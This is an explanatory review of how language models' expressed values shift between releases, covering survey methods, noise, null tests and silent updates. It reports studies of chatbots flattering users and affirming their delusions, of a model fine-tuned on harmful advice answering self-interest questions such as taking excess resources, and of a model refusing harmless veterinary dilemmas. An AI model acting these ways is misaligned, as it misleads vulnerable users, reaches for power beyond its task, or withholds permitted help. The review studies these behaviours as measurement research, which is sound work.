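# How much a language model's expressed values shift between versions from one developer, and what causes the shift

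## What are a model's expressed values, and what changes when a new version is released?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek train these models, offer them to the public as assistants and replace them often. People ask the assistants for more than facts. In an example from *Values in the wild*, Anthropic's summary of research on its Claude models, a parent wants tips on looking after a new baby, and the answer can favour caution or convenience. Others ask outright whether abortion is justifiable, or whether their country should admit fewer immigrants. When a developer replaces a model with a new version, the same question may get a different answer.

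A model's expressed values are the positions and priorities that show in its answers. A value shift is a difference in expressed values between two releases, or between two points in the training of one model. A release is a version that the developer publishes under a separate name or number.

The word "expressed" limits the claim to what appears in a model's responses. Huang, Durmus and colleagues, in *Values in the Wild*, the paper behind Anthropic's summary, define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question. They infer values from patterns in the responses and make no claim about the model's intrinsic properties. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of research that gives psychological tests to models, similarly define a model's "value" or "personality" as a systematic pattern of responses,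 whether or not anything underlies it. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) goes a little further and defines values as latent positions underlying the answers, though it still measures only the answers.

The restriction has a practical reason as well as a philosophical one. Theories of human values assume that a person's values hold fairly steady across situations. But Ye and colleagues report that models' questionnaire results frequently differ from the values they express in open-ended exchanges, and that the results also change with the role a prompt assigns. If a questionnaire and a conversation disagree, neither is obviously the model's real view. Both show expressed values in different settings, and a shift in one setting need not appear in the other.

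### Three ways to elicit them

The easiest method is to give the model a survey question written for people, instruct it to reply with only a number or a letter, and record the reply. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) did this with five successive GPT models from OpenAI in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. Their prompt told the model that it was "an average human being" responding to a survey. For four of the models, they repeated every question under ten wordings of that instruction, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", and averaged the results. They tried only one wording on the oldest model, GPT-3, because OpenAI withdrew it before they could test more.

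Survey items are useful mainly because large samples of people have answered them too, but they assume that the respondent has a human life. Questions about national pride or signing petitions, for example, don't apply to a model. Such questions make sense if the model is told to answer as an average human being, but its reply could then just as easily be a guess about the average person as its own position. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, instead dropped questions on income, health and personal experience and changed phrases like "your life" to "human life".

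Open questions are closer to ordinary use. Bhatia and colleagues assembled 550 of them, fifty on each of eleven topics, from prompts written by people in 75 countries. The model answers each question five times in free text. A second model, GPT-4o, then assigns each answer a probability for each of three stances: support, neutral and oppose. The model's value on a topic is this set of three probabilities, averaged over all its answers on that topic. The stance is towards the topic rather than the question's wording, so a "yes" to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" counts as opposing immigration. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers by hand and found 92% agreement. The method loses some detail, because a refusal to take sides and a long, balanced essay can both be classed as neutral.

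Researchers can also study real conversations between users and the model instead of asking test questions. Huang and colleagues started with 700,000 anonymised Claude.ai conversations from one week of February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer called for judgement. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet name the values shown in the answers. For example, if a user complains that a job does not match the role on offer, an assistant that suggests reshaping the role shows "personal agency", while one that suggests treating it as a chance to build new skills shows "professional growth". This produced 3,307 distinct labels, which human reviewers found fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time. Anthropic's July 2026 study, *Claude’s values across models and languages*, merged the labels into 339 and had Claude mark each as present or absent in 309,815 further conversations, drawn equally from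 three Claude models.

Most of these labels describe priorities in dealing with a person, rather than opinions on issues such as abortion. The most common in the 2025 data were "helpfulness", "professionalism" and "transparency". A model could change a good deal on these and still give the same answers to a political questionnaire, or change its answers while the labels stayed the same. Users also choose the subjects, so a change in what they ask can look like a change in the model. Anthropic therefore controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. The method still has two weaknesses, which Anthropic had acknowledged in its earlier summary. Claude labels Claude's conversations and may be inclined to find its own principles in them, and the method needs real traffic, so nobody can run it before a model is released.

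### The World Values Survey and its map

Much of the survey work on models borrows from the World Values Survey (WVS), an international survey of people that has run since 1981. Its founder, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, and his colleague Christian Welzel used it to build a two-dimensional map. People's answers on religion, authority, sex, trust and politics tend to be correlated, and Inglehart and Welzel (2010) report in *Changing Mass Priorities* that two dimensions account for over half of the variation between countries across dozens of questions.

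One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. In *Exploring the Unknown*, Inglehart and Welzel (2005) describe traditional societies as stressing family ties, deference to authority, absolute moral standards and national pride, and as rejecting divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. Secular-rational societies have the opposite preferences. The other axis runs from survival to self-expression. People at the survival end put economic and physical security first, trust others less and tend to be intolerant of outsiders, while those at the self-expression end care more about tolerance, well-being and quality of life. A society can be secular without being self-expressive. For instance, decades of communist rule left countries with more emphasis on both secular and survival values than their wealth alone would predict.

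Ten questions determine a position on the map, five for each axis. According to a question sheet titled *Inglehart's values*, the questions for the traditional–secular axis cover the importance of God, whether abortion is justifiable, national pride, respect for authority, and which qualities children should learn at home. The questions for the other axis cover happiness, signing petitions, whether homosexuality is justifiable, trust in other people, and a choice among national aims such as maintaining order or protecting freedom of speech.

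Take the first of these. "How important is God in your life?" has a scale from 1, not at all important, to 10, very important. The share of people who call God very important ranges from 98% in some countries to 3% in others, so the item separates societies sharply. To place a respondent, researchers subtract the average answer and divide by the standard deviation, which turns the raw score into a measure of how unusual the answer is. They multiply the result by a weight. The weights come from principal component analysis, a technique that finds the few combinations of answers capturing most of the variation. They then add up the weighted answers to all ten questions and rescale the total. With the constants that Tao and colleagues use, a respondent who changes the answer about God by Δx, and nothing else, moves along the traditional–secular axis by

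$$\Delta y = 1.61 \times w \times \frac{\Delta x}{s}$$

where s is the standard deviation of people's answers and w is the item's weight on that axis. Positive numbers are secular and w is negative for this item, so going from 3 to 8 carries the respondent towards the traditional end. The arithmetic for a model is identical.

Because the map is based on only ten answers, a change in any one of them can move a model's position. A new release may move because its answers differ across the board or because it handles one question about God differently, and the map doesn't show which. Two models at the same position may also disagree on many questions, since the two axes capture only 39% of the variation in individual answers in Tao and colleagues' data. The map still gives a useful sense of scale because countries' positions on it are stable. Inglehart and Welzel found that countries' scores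 from one wave of the survey to the next correlate at 0.92 on the traditional–secular axis and 0.95 on the other.

### What post-training consists of

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of books, articles and websites. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Post-training is all later training, and its stages differ mainly in where the corrections to the model's behavior come from.

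In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect requests paired with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. The model imitates any attitudes the responses contain, along with their format and tone.

Preference training uses comparisons between two answers to the same request, one of which is marked as better. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people will prefer. An algorithm such as PPO then adjusts the assistant towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. In both methods, the assistant learns from how the preferred answer differs from the rejected one.

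Reasoning training replaces the judge with a program that checks results. The pipeline in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), for example, uses two collections of mathematics problems, plus instructions whose fulfilment a fixed rule can check. GRPO, a common algorithm for this stage, has the model attempt the same problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. According to Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a model learns form from SFT, taste from preference training, and judgement from training against a checker. A program that checks mathematics doesn't reward any view on abortion, but the model's answers on such subjects may still change, because the same network produces both the mathematics and the moral advice.

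In distillation, the correction comes from another model, called the teacher. The student model may learn to copy the teacher's finished text or, as in *Limite 1B* (2026), to match the scores the teacher gives to every possible next word.

The terms "safety tuning" and "character training", by contrast, refer to the purpose of the training. A developer decides how the model should handle harmful or sensitive requests, or which traits it should show, and then trains towards that with the same kinds of signal. Anthropic describes its character training similarly, as choosing preferred behaviours and training Claude to produce outputs that fit them.

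Developers don't all run these training stages in the same order. The open models in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, went through SFT, then DPO, then training against a checker. *Limite 1B* began with distillation and used DPO before SFT. For its V4 series, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with SFT and GRPO, then merged them into a single model by distillation.

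### What can differ between two releases

Between releases, a developer may change any of these stages, their data, or their order. It may also use a new base model trained on different text. Size can change too, even within a single release. For example, DeepSeek published one version of V4 with 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and another with 284 billion. Ye and colleagues conclude that larger and more heavily aligned models generally score higher on socially desirable values. Larger models have often had more post-training too, so this finding combines the effects of size and post-training.

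Some differences involve no training. One source is the default system prompt, which the developer places before every conversation in its own app. Researchers who reach the model through a programming interface usually don't get this text. When Tao and colleagues changed one sentence of GPT-4o's system prompt to name Jordan as the respondent's country of birth and residence, the distance between the model's position and Jordan's on the map fell from 4.10 to 0.36, with no change to the model's weights. This is an extreme case, because telling a model to answer as a Jordanian is a far blunter instruction than anything in a normal default prompt.

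The reasoning setting determines whether a model works through a question before answering, and for how long. Libovický asked small open models WVS questions, once requesting only a score and once requesting a justification first, and measured the average squared gap between their answers and those of Americans. For comparison, with answers scaled from 0 to 1, the gap is 0.009 between Britain and the United States and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. Reasoning first reduced Mistral's gap from 0.041 to 0.022 when its words were sampled with some randomness, as is normal in chat products, but raised it from 0.094 to 0.188 when the model always chose its most likely next word. The models had seven to nine billion parameters and reasoned because a prompt told them to, so a current model with a trained reasoning mode may well behave differently.

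In the Mistral result, the effect of reasoning changed direction with the sampling method, so researchers can't subtract a single "effect of reasoning" to isolate the other causes. The difference between two releases reflects everything that changed, including such interactions and some run-to-run noise, so it does not by itself measure what post-training did.

Researchers who have compared releases mostly acknowledge that a comparison doesn't show why the values shifted. Tao and colleagues found that the GPT models varied along the traditional–secular axis, and suggested human feedback as a cause for GPT-3.5-turbo and an added rule-based reward for GPT-4. OpenAI had published little about how it trained the later models, and they wrote that they could only speculate. Anthropic has full access to its own training records, but it also says that finding a shift between Claude models doesn't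 explain it. Each Claude model reflects a somewhat different approach to character training and many other fine-tuning decisions.

To isolate the effect of post-training, Bhatia and colleagues took a single base model, trained it on a known dataset, saved copies along the way and put the same questions to every copy. Any difference between two copies' answers, beyond noise, is due to the training between them. Their experiments don't measure the contribution of pretraining, and the models they describe have three to eight billion parameters, while the larger of DeepSeek's V4 models has 1.6 trillion.

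## How can a real shift be told from noise?

A difference between two releases needs explaining only if it is larger than the differences that appear when the model hasn't changed, which can be large. The same model may answer a question differently an hour later, or give another opinion because "no" now comes before "yes" in the prompt. A study that measures each release once, with one wording, will count either of these as a shift in values.

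### Four sources of false shifts

Sampling is the most obvious source of noise. A chat model normally draws each word at random from a set of likely candidates, so its answers to the same question vary, and some models vary much more than others. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Haonan Huang of Princeton put twenty moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and collected 1.35 million answers. Days or weeks later, Huang sent thousands of the same prompts to three of the models again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 97.5%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna only 85.6%. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so none of the three models' average positions moved by more than 0.007 on a scale from −1 to 1.

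Averaging many answers reduces sampling noise fairly well, and Libovický recommends using dozens of samples. Switching off the randomness is a poor substitute because the result may not be typical of what users see. When Libovický did this with Llama 3, its scores were about a third further from those of American respondents than with ordinary sampling.

Question wording and answer order are harder to average away, since they can push every answer in the same direction. A model that approves of some course of action should say yes to "do you approve?" and no to "do you oppose?". Huang asked both, and printed "yes" first in half of the prompts and "no" first in the other half. Let p₊ be the share of answers that favour the course when "yes" is the favourable answer, and p₋ the share when "no" is. Then

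$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

The sum z estimates the model's position, because the pull of the word cancels out, and the difference b estimates that pull, because the position cancels out. For courses that break a moral rule for the greater good, Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a z of −0.14 and a b of −0.70. Solving for the two shares gives about 8% and 78%. The model mostly answered "no" to both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", so the first question alone would have indicated strong disapproval and the second alone would have indicated approval.

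These habits differ between models and settings. With "yes" printed first, Sonnet 4.5's bias was larger, at −0.91, and it shrank by 0.70 when the model reasoned before answering. Luna had almost no bias towards either word. It did have a preference of 0.42, on the same scale, for affirming whatever the question proposed, which appeared only when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. If a new release differs from its predecessor only in having lost the habit of saying no, a survey that uses one wording will wrongly show a change in moral values.

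If a scoring script has no category for refusals and records them as "neutral" or as the midpoint of the scale, a release that declines more questions looks more moderate. Huang logged refusals separately and excluded two veterinary dilemmas from the main comparison. Sonnet 4.5 had refused them in all of more than 12,000 prompts, while Luna answered them all.

An answer in an unexpected format can be lost in the same way. When asked to reply with a plus or minus sign, Haiku 4.5 added stray formatting characters, so a strict program could read only 12% of its answers, while a more tolerant one read 97.5%. With Sonnet 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, the strict program lost more answers on the dilemmas where the model's position was weak, so dropping those answers would have made the model look more decided than it was.

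The last source of noise is the judge model that labels free-text answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that a judge doesn't have to be perfect to detect a change. If the judge has the same biases when it rates both versions, those biases cancel in the comparison, though it will still miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots. If researchers change the judge between measurements, the biases may no longer cancel.

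The effect of changing the judge probably depends on what it has to classify. In part of Huang's study, models gave their decisions in their own words, and two judge models from different developers labelled the answers. The judges agreed on 99.3% of them. In the 22,471 cases where both judges found a decision, they never gave it opposite labels. All 159 disagreements were about whether the answer gave a decision at all. On a set of deliberately hard cases, Huang's own labels for that question matched those of the two judges only 88% and 78% of the time. A new judge is therefore unlikely to turn support into opposition, but it could easily change the share of answers counted as neutral.

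### The null test

The simplest check is to measure the same model twice. Kaplan calls this a null test and used it in a study of models fine-tuned on harmful advice, but it works for any comparison. Each of 40 model configurations answered every question in two independent runs, and a judge model marked the answers as aligned or not. Both runs came from the same model, so the true difference was zero, whatever the judge's biases. On questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more resources than its task needs, two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

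Kaplan used 30 questions on self-interest, each in six paraphrases. A model that mishandles one paraphrase of a question will often mishandle the others, so the six are not independent evidence. Kaplan therefore calculated the uncertainty from the 30 questions rather than the 180 wordings. Counting every paraphrase as a separate observation makes results look more certain than they are.

The same data show how large a change a study could have missed. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as the smallest change that the test would catch 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level:

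$$\text{minimum detectable drift} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE \approx 2.8 \times SE$$

SE is the standard error, the typical size of the random error in the measured difference. A measured difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for the test to detect it four times out of five. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions.

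With 30 questions, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points for a reasoning model that gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time. It was 8 to 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which gave the aligned answer about 63% of the time and so varied more. With 35 single questions about harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points across the models, so a test of that size could miss quite a large change. A better judge would have helped little, because the judge accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability.

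Few studies of how models change have included such a check. The closest earlier example Kaplan found is by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. They also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, and reported rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

A null test that repeats identical prompts covers only sampling noise, because both runs share the same wording, order and judge. An example with invented numbers shows what it can miss. Suppose two versions of a model answer a 10-point question 20 times each. The older version averages 3.0 and the newer one 4.0, and each has a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the gap is

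$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{20} + \frac{0.5^2}{20}} \approx 0.16$$

so the gap of 1.0 is about six standard errors, far more than sampling could produce. Now suppose that a rewording with the same meaning moves the older version by 1.2, to 4.2, and leaves the newer one at 4.0. The older version now has the higher score. Two thousand runs of the original wording would shrink the standard error to about 0.016 and still not reveal the problem. Had the rewording moved both versions by 1.2, the gap would have survived.

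The comparison therefore depends on how much the gap between versions varies across wordings. If the gap had a standard deviation of 0.8 (again an invented figure) over ten wordings, the standard error of the average gap would be about 0.25, and an average gap of 1.0 would still be about four standard errors from zero.

Rewording questions can move a model's measured position far more than repeating them does. When Huang repeated identical prompts, Sonnet 4.5's average position moved by about 0.002. When Huang recast the questions more thoroughly instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", it moved by 0.18, from −0.14 to +0.04, even though both sets of questions were balanced between the two directions.

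### How large the noise is in practice

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested eight models from six developers with a 42-question survey on subjects such as human nature, the source of morality and the purpose of life. Each model took the survey ten times, with the answer options reshuffled on every call. On average, two attempts by the same model differed on 13% of the questions, compared with 22% for attempts by two different models.

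Individual models vary widely around these averages. Claude Opus 5 disagreed with itself on 5% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 21%. If an equally consistent successor to Opus 5 disagreed with it on 15% of the questions, that would be three times the noise. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same 15% would be within the noise. The noise floor has to be measured on the models being compared, since a figure from another model may be wrong by a factor of four.

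In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations from each of four lines of small open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, under three prompt formats. The benchmarks cover truthfulness, social bias, and the handling of toxic or sensitive text. Scores changed by an average of 8.00 percentage points between adjacent generations, and almost half of the changes were for the worse. Qwen's score on one social-bias test went from 41% to 65% and then back to 43%.

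For comparison, scores changed by 2.22 points on average in a simulation where every generation in a line had the same underlying accuracy. A rough calculation gives nearly the same number. With 200 questions in three formats, the score of a model that is right half the time has a standard error of √(0.25/600), or 2.0 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 2.9 points, and the average size of a random difference is about 0.8 times that, or 2.3 points.

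This estimate treats the three formats as independent, which they aren't, since the same model is answering the same questions. If the formats added no information at all, the floor would rise to about 4 points, still only half of the observed change. The estimate also errs in the other direction, because both generations answered the same 200 questions, which removes some of the noise. A paired test, which compares the two generations question by question, would settle the matter, but Fan and colleagues didn't keep the individual answers. They present the ratio of 3.6 between the observed and simulated changes as a description, not a significance test. Treating unreadable answers as wrong raised the average change slightly, to 8.93 points. The results show that generations can differ well beyond chance, but they don't measure how far opinions move, because these benchmarks score answers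 against a key.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested five chatbot configurations through ordinary chat apps. Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, each configuration scored 40 actions of the last four US administrations from −5 (very harmful) to +5 (very beneficial). The configurations were Mistral's assistant, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, which control how much it reasons. The order of the actions changed every day but was the same for both runs on a given day.

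Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points per action for the Claude models and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. One more day of news can hardly change the verdict on a policy from years ago, so Vasilyev attributes most of this jump to the new order. After that, the differences grew slowly. For every configuration except Mistral, answers 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points between different models on the same day. The two Opus settings were an exception, as they differed from each other by only 0.38 points, about as much as each differed from itself.

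These results suggest that a real shift between releases should be larger than the variation in each model's own answers to the same questions, and should persist when the questions are reworded and reordered. Its size can then be compared with the gap between different models. On Vasilyev's items, an average difference of 0.5 between two releases would be no more than one model's drift over 25 days, while 0.8 would match the difference between two different models. A study that reports no shift should state the smallest change it could have detected. Refusals should be reported separately, and the same judge should rate both releases.

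### Silent updates

All of this assumes that a model's name refers to the same system on both dates, which was not true of Mistral in Vasilyev's study. On 27 September, Mistral moved the account to a new version of its app. The company had announced a phased migration in its release notes but did not state which model ran behind the new "Think" option, and the first visible sign of the change was a renamed privacy mode. Comments immediately grew from about 31 to 90 characters, average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and the average size of the scores dropped from 3.2 to 2.5. Mistral's scores also moved 40% closer to the average of the other chatbots. This single change accounts for most of the difference of about 1.0 point between Mistral's answers 25 days apart, although the answers seem to drift steadily if one ignores the date of the change.

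Vasilyev also found two temporary changes. On six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 gave August 2026 as the end of its training data, instead of January. On exactly those days, its comments were about 16% longer and it rated the hypothetical reforms in a second questionnaire as less beneficial, although its scores for presidential actions hardly changed. Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral on five of the seven days before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, then returned to normal. At the higher effort setting, it scored 14% of the actions zero on those days, compared with 2.5% or less on other days. Because Vasilyev had picked out the five days by looking at the data, the fairer test compares all the days before the release with all the days after it. On that test, 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly.

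Opus 5's description of itself showed no sign of this episode, and Vasilyev does not know its cause. A researcher who tested Opus 5 on 18 September and Opus 5.5 a week later could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the new release was more opinionated, when Opus 5 itself had changed in the meantime.

Vasilyev recounts that Cen and colleagues had earlier seen similar changes when they questioned twelve models nearly every day through the 2024 US election season. The answers sometimes drifted slowly and sometimes jumped, and some of the jumps matched no known update.

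Companies can easily change their chat apps, but test results can also shift in the interface that programmers use, even when the model identifier stays the same. Anthropic describes its identifiers as fixed snapshots and says that it doesn't update their weights or configuration, but it warns that the surrounding software, such as safety classifiers and the system that routes requests, can cause "minor differences". Huang compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers under one identifier in June and August 2026, seven weeks apart. A measure of how strongly answer order affected the model roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091. A related measure, of the gap between "approve" and "oppose" questions, stayed at −0.273 to three decimal places.

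The halving was measured on only 11 matched groups of prompts, though two larger comparisons showed similar drops of 41 to 48%. It is a change in how the model handles a questionnaire and isn't evidence that its moral positions moved. In the same period, the model also began to refuse the two veterinary dilemmas. At its low reasoning setting, it reasoned before 59% of its answers in June and before none in August. Huang could not tell which part of the system was responsible.

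Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) report a much larger change in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They had one model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs in 20-turn conversations, and graders marked the chatbot's replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating the delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed between ChatGPT-5 results obtained two months apart under the same model name.

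This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the two sets of figures came from different tests. The August figures came from SpiralBench, the benchmark whose method Kirgis and colleagues adapted, while the October figures came from their own tests, which used fewer scenarios. The change in testing may explain some of the difference. OpenAI can also point the model name they used, gpt-5-chat-latest, to a newer version at any time. Their study does show that results depend on how a model is accessed as well as on the date. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app, even though OpenAI's documentation presents the two as equivalent for testing.

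Huang recommends repeating part of the earlier measurement before combining data from different dates. When comparing releases, it would also be sensible to query both on the same days and over more than one week. Open models avoid most of the problem because researchers can keep a copy of the weights, but Kaplan's readings of an unmodified open model still varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

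### Do surveys of models measure anything?

Some researchers think that survey answers from models are too unstable to count as opinions. Vasilyev summarises two of their findings. Röttger and colleagues found in 2024 that models take different positions when they can answer freely than when they must choose from set options. Barmettler (2026) found that models' abstract positions do not predict how they vote on concrete referendums. Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say no to both versions of a question also supports the sceptics' view.

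Libovický raises the subtler objection that a model could match a country's average answer to each question without combining opinions the way its people do. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for instance, are also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of survey questions, across the people in each country and across repeated runs of each model, and then measured the distance between the resulting patterns. The distance between pairs of countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral's pattern was 1.62 away from the American one in the setting where its average answers came closest to Americans'.

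Whether a shift appears can also depend on the statistic used. Two common measures of the distance between a model and a population had a correlation of only 0.47 across Libovický's tests, or 0.72 when he compared rankings. A new release may therefore move "closer to Americans" on one measure but not on the other.

There is also evidence of stability. Vasilyev reports that Moore and colleagues found in 2024 that models' answers are fairly consistent across paraphrases, formats and languages, though less so on controversial topics. Lopez-Sola and colleagues paraphrased every item in a second survey, on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The models' scores on the two versions correlated at 0.99 and differed by 0.15 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5.

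Huang provides perhaps the best reply, because the same study documents the biases thoroughly. Besides asking yes-no questions, Huang had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales, in 24 formats. A model's position on a single dilemma varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across the formats, while its positions on different dilemmas covered most of the range from −1 to 1. These ratings also agreed well with the decisions that models wrote in their own words, with a median correlation of 0.87. The two methods share no answer options, so they would be unlikely to agree unless they measured something stable.

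Huang's results suggest that giving two releases the same flawed survey isn't a reliable way to compare them, at least if the survey uses a single wording. The survey's distortions would cancel if they were the same for both releases, but they differ between models. Even Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5, two releases in one line, have quite different biases. Balanced questions remove much of the distortion, though the shift of 0.18 after Huang's more thorough rewording shows that some remains.

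Instability is therefore a fair criticism of many existing surveys. Of the 25 earlier studies that Libovický lists, ten appear to have used only one sampled answer, or only the model's most likely answer, for each prompt. The criticism is much less convincing for surveys that use many samples and several balanced wordings. Barmettler found a different problem that more samples won't fix. A model can give the same answer to an abstract question every time and still vote the other way on a concrete proposal, so a well-measured shift in survey answers doesn't necessarily mean that the advice people get has changed.

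## How far have survey answers moved between releases?

In June 2026, The Economist put questions from the World Values Survey to 25 leading models and plotted the results on the Inglehart–Welzel map. *AI Worldviews* (Tunguz, 2026), a commentary on the test, reports that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, R1 and V4 Flash, lie at opposite ends of the axis from traditional to secular values, while R1 nearly matches OpenAI's GPT-4o. At least on that axis, R1's expressed values differed more from V4 Flash's than from GPT-4o's.

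Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post with long excerpts from the article, places most of the other models in the secular and self-expressive corner, generally further out than the countries there. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, lay well towards the traditional end. The Economist also gave the models the questions of the VOTER Survey, a regular poll of American voters, and used the answers to place them on an economic and a social axis. Only DeepSeek V3.2, the predecessor of V4, came out as socially conservative. All the others favoured affirmative action for women and minorities.

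V3.2's result comes from a different questionnaire than R1's and V4 Flash's, so the three results don't form a single trend. The ten questions behind the map don't include affirmative action, and a model can oppose affirmative action and still call God unimportant.

Both accounts are second-hand, and neither gives coordinates, the wording of the prompt or the number of runs. Noise is especially likely with V4 Flash, which gave inconsistent answers to 21% of the questions in Lopez-Sola and colleagues' worldview survey. At that rate, about one of the five questions on the traditional–secular axis would get a different answer in a repeat run. That could make a model's position less certain but would hardly move it from one end of the axis to the other. If Tunguz describes the chart correctly, the difference is probably real.

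### Which DeepSeek models share a base?

Tunguz attributes the gap between R1 and V4 Flash to different post-training choices, and the similarity between R1 and GPT-4o to shared training data and similar human labellers, but offers no evidence for either explanation. The two DeepSeek models also started from different base models, which could account for some of the gap.

R1 and V4 Flash have different base models. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), states that R1 builds on DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, reports that V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and that DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 Flash's base model is smaller than V3-Base and has a different design, and DeepSeek trained it on 32 trillion tokens.

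The training text changed too. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. For V4, it started from the V3 data, filtered out machine-generated and templated web pages, added long documents such as scientific papers, and enlarged the multilingual part to capture lesser-known knowledge from different cultures. DeepSeek doesn't link these changes to values, but a change in the languages and cultures covered by the training text could plausibly affect a model's answers about God or national pride.

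The Economist also tested Talkie, an extreme case because it was trained only on text from before 1931. Talkie answered that God was extremely important and that it was "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". Its answers also showed stronger support for law and order than those of any frontier model. DeepSeek's training corpora don't differ from one another as much as Talkie's differs from a modern one, so this result shows that pretraining can shift the relevant answers, but not how much of DeepSeek's gap it explains.

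Post-training also changed. For R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, then used reinforcement learning, including safety training, on a wide mix of prompts. For V4, it merged more than ten specialist models by distillation. For tasks that no program can check, it also replaced the conventional reward model with the model under training, which grades answers against written criteria and is itself trained to grade. The gap between R1 and V4 Flash is the combined effect of these changes and the new base model, any of which could affect expressed values.

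Giving V3, R1, V3.2 and V4 Flash the same survey several times would separate the effects of the base model from those of post-training much better than comparing only R1 with V4 Flash. V3 and R1 share a base model, and R1 reused some of V3's fine-tuning data, so any difference between them beyond noise would have to come from post-training or from the reasoning R1 does before it answers. V3.2 and V4 Flash have different base models but similar post-training. DeepSeek writes that the V4 pipeline largely mirrored V3.2's, except that distillation replaced one stage of reinforcement learning. V3.2's base has the same total and active parameter counts as V3's, 671 billion and 37 billion, which is consistent with a common origin but doesn't prove one.

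*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, introduces another new base model, trained on a more diverse corpus that includes images. Any difference in survey answers between V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash could therefore again come from new pretraining, new post-training or both.

The similarity between R1 and GPT-4o may not need a special explanation, because Chinese models' answers are usually close to those of American models. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave the WVS and a moral foundations questionnaire to ten Chinese and ten American models and found that all of them answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

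### How the test itself could widen the gap

R1 always reasons before it answers, whereas V4 Flash has three modes, one of which skips reasoning. The choice of mode can make a large difference to survey answers. Kaplan fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on correct advice only. The model trained on mostly harmful advice had a share of aligned answers to questions about self-interest that was 30 percentage points lower with reasoning off, but only 1 point lower with reasoning on, which is within the noise. Two tests of the same weights can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model has changed, although Kaplan's questions weren't about religion or tradition and the fine-tuning was deliberately harmful.

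The role a prompt assigns can also shift a model's answers a long way, as Tao and colleagues' experiment with a Jordanian respondent showed. Suppose two releases receive a prompt to answer as an average human being. One estimates what most people think about God, while the other ignores the role and answers that God plays no part in its life. Their scores would be far apart on the traditional–secular axis because they interpreted the instruction differently, even if they gave identical advice about religion.

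Survey answers also vary with the language of the questions. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu repeatedly asked GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models 260 WVS questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered more by language than by model. A gap between two DeepSeek releases in English may therefore be larger or smaller in Chinese, the language many of their users use.

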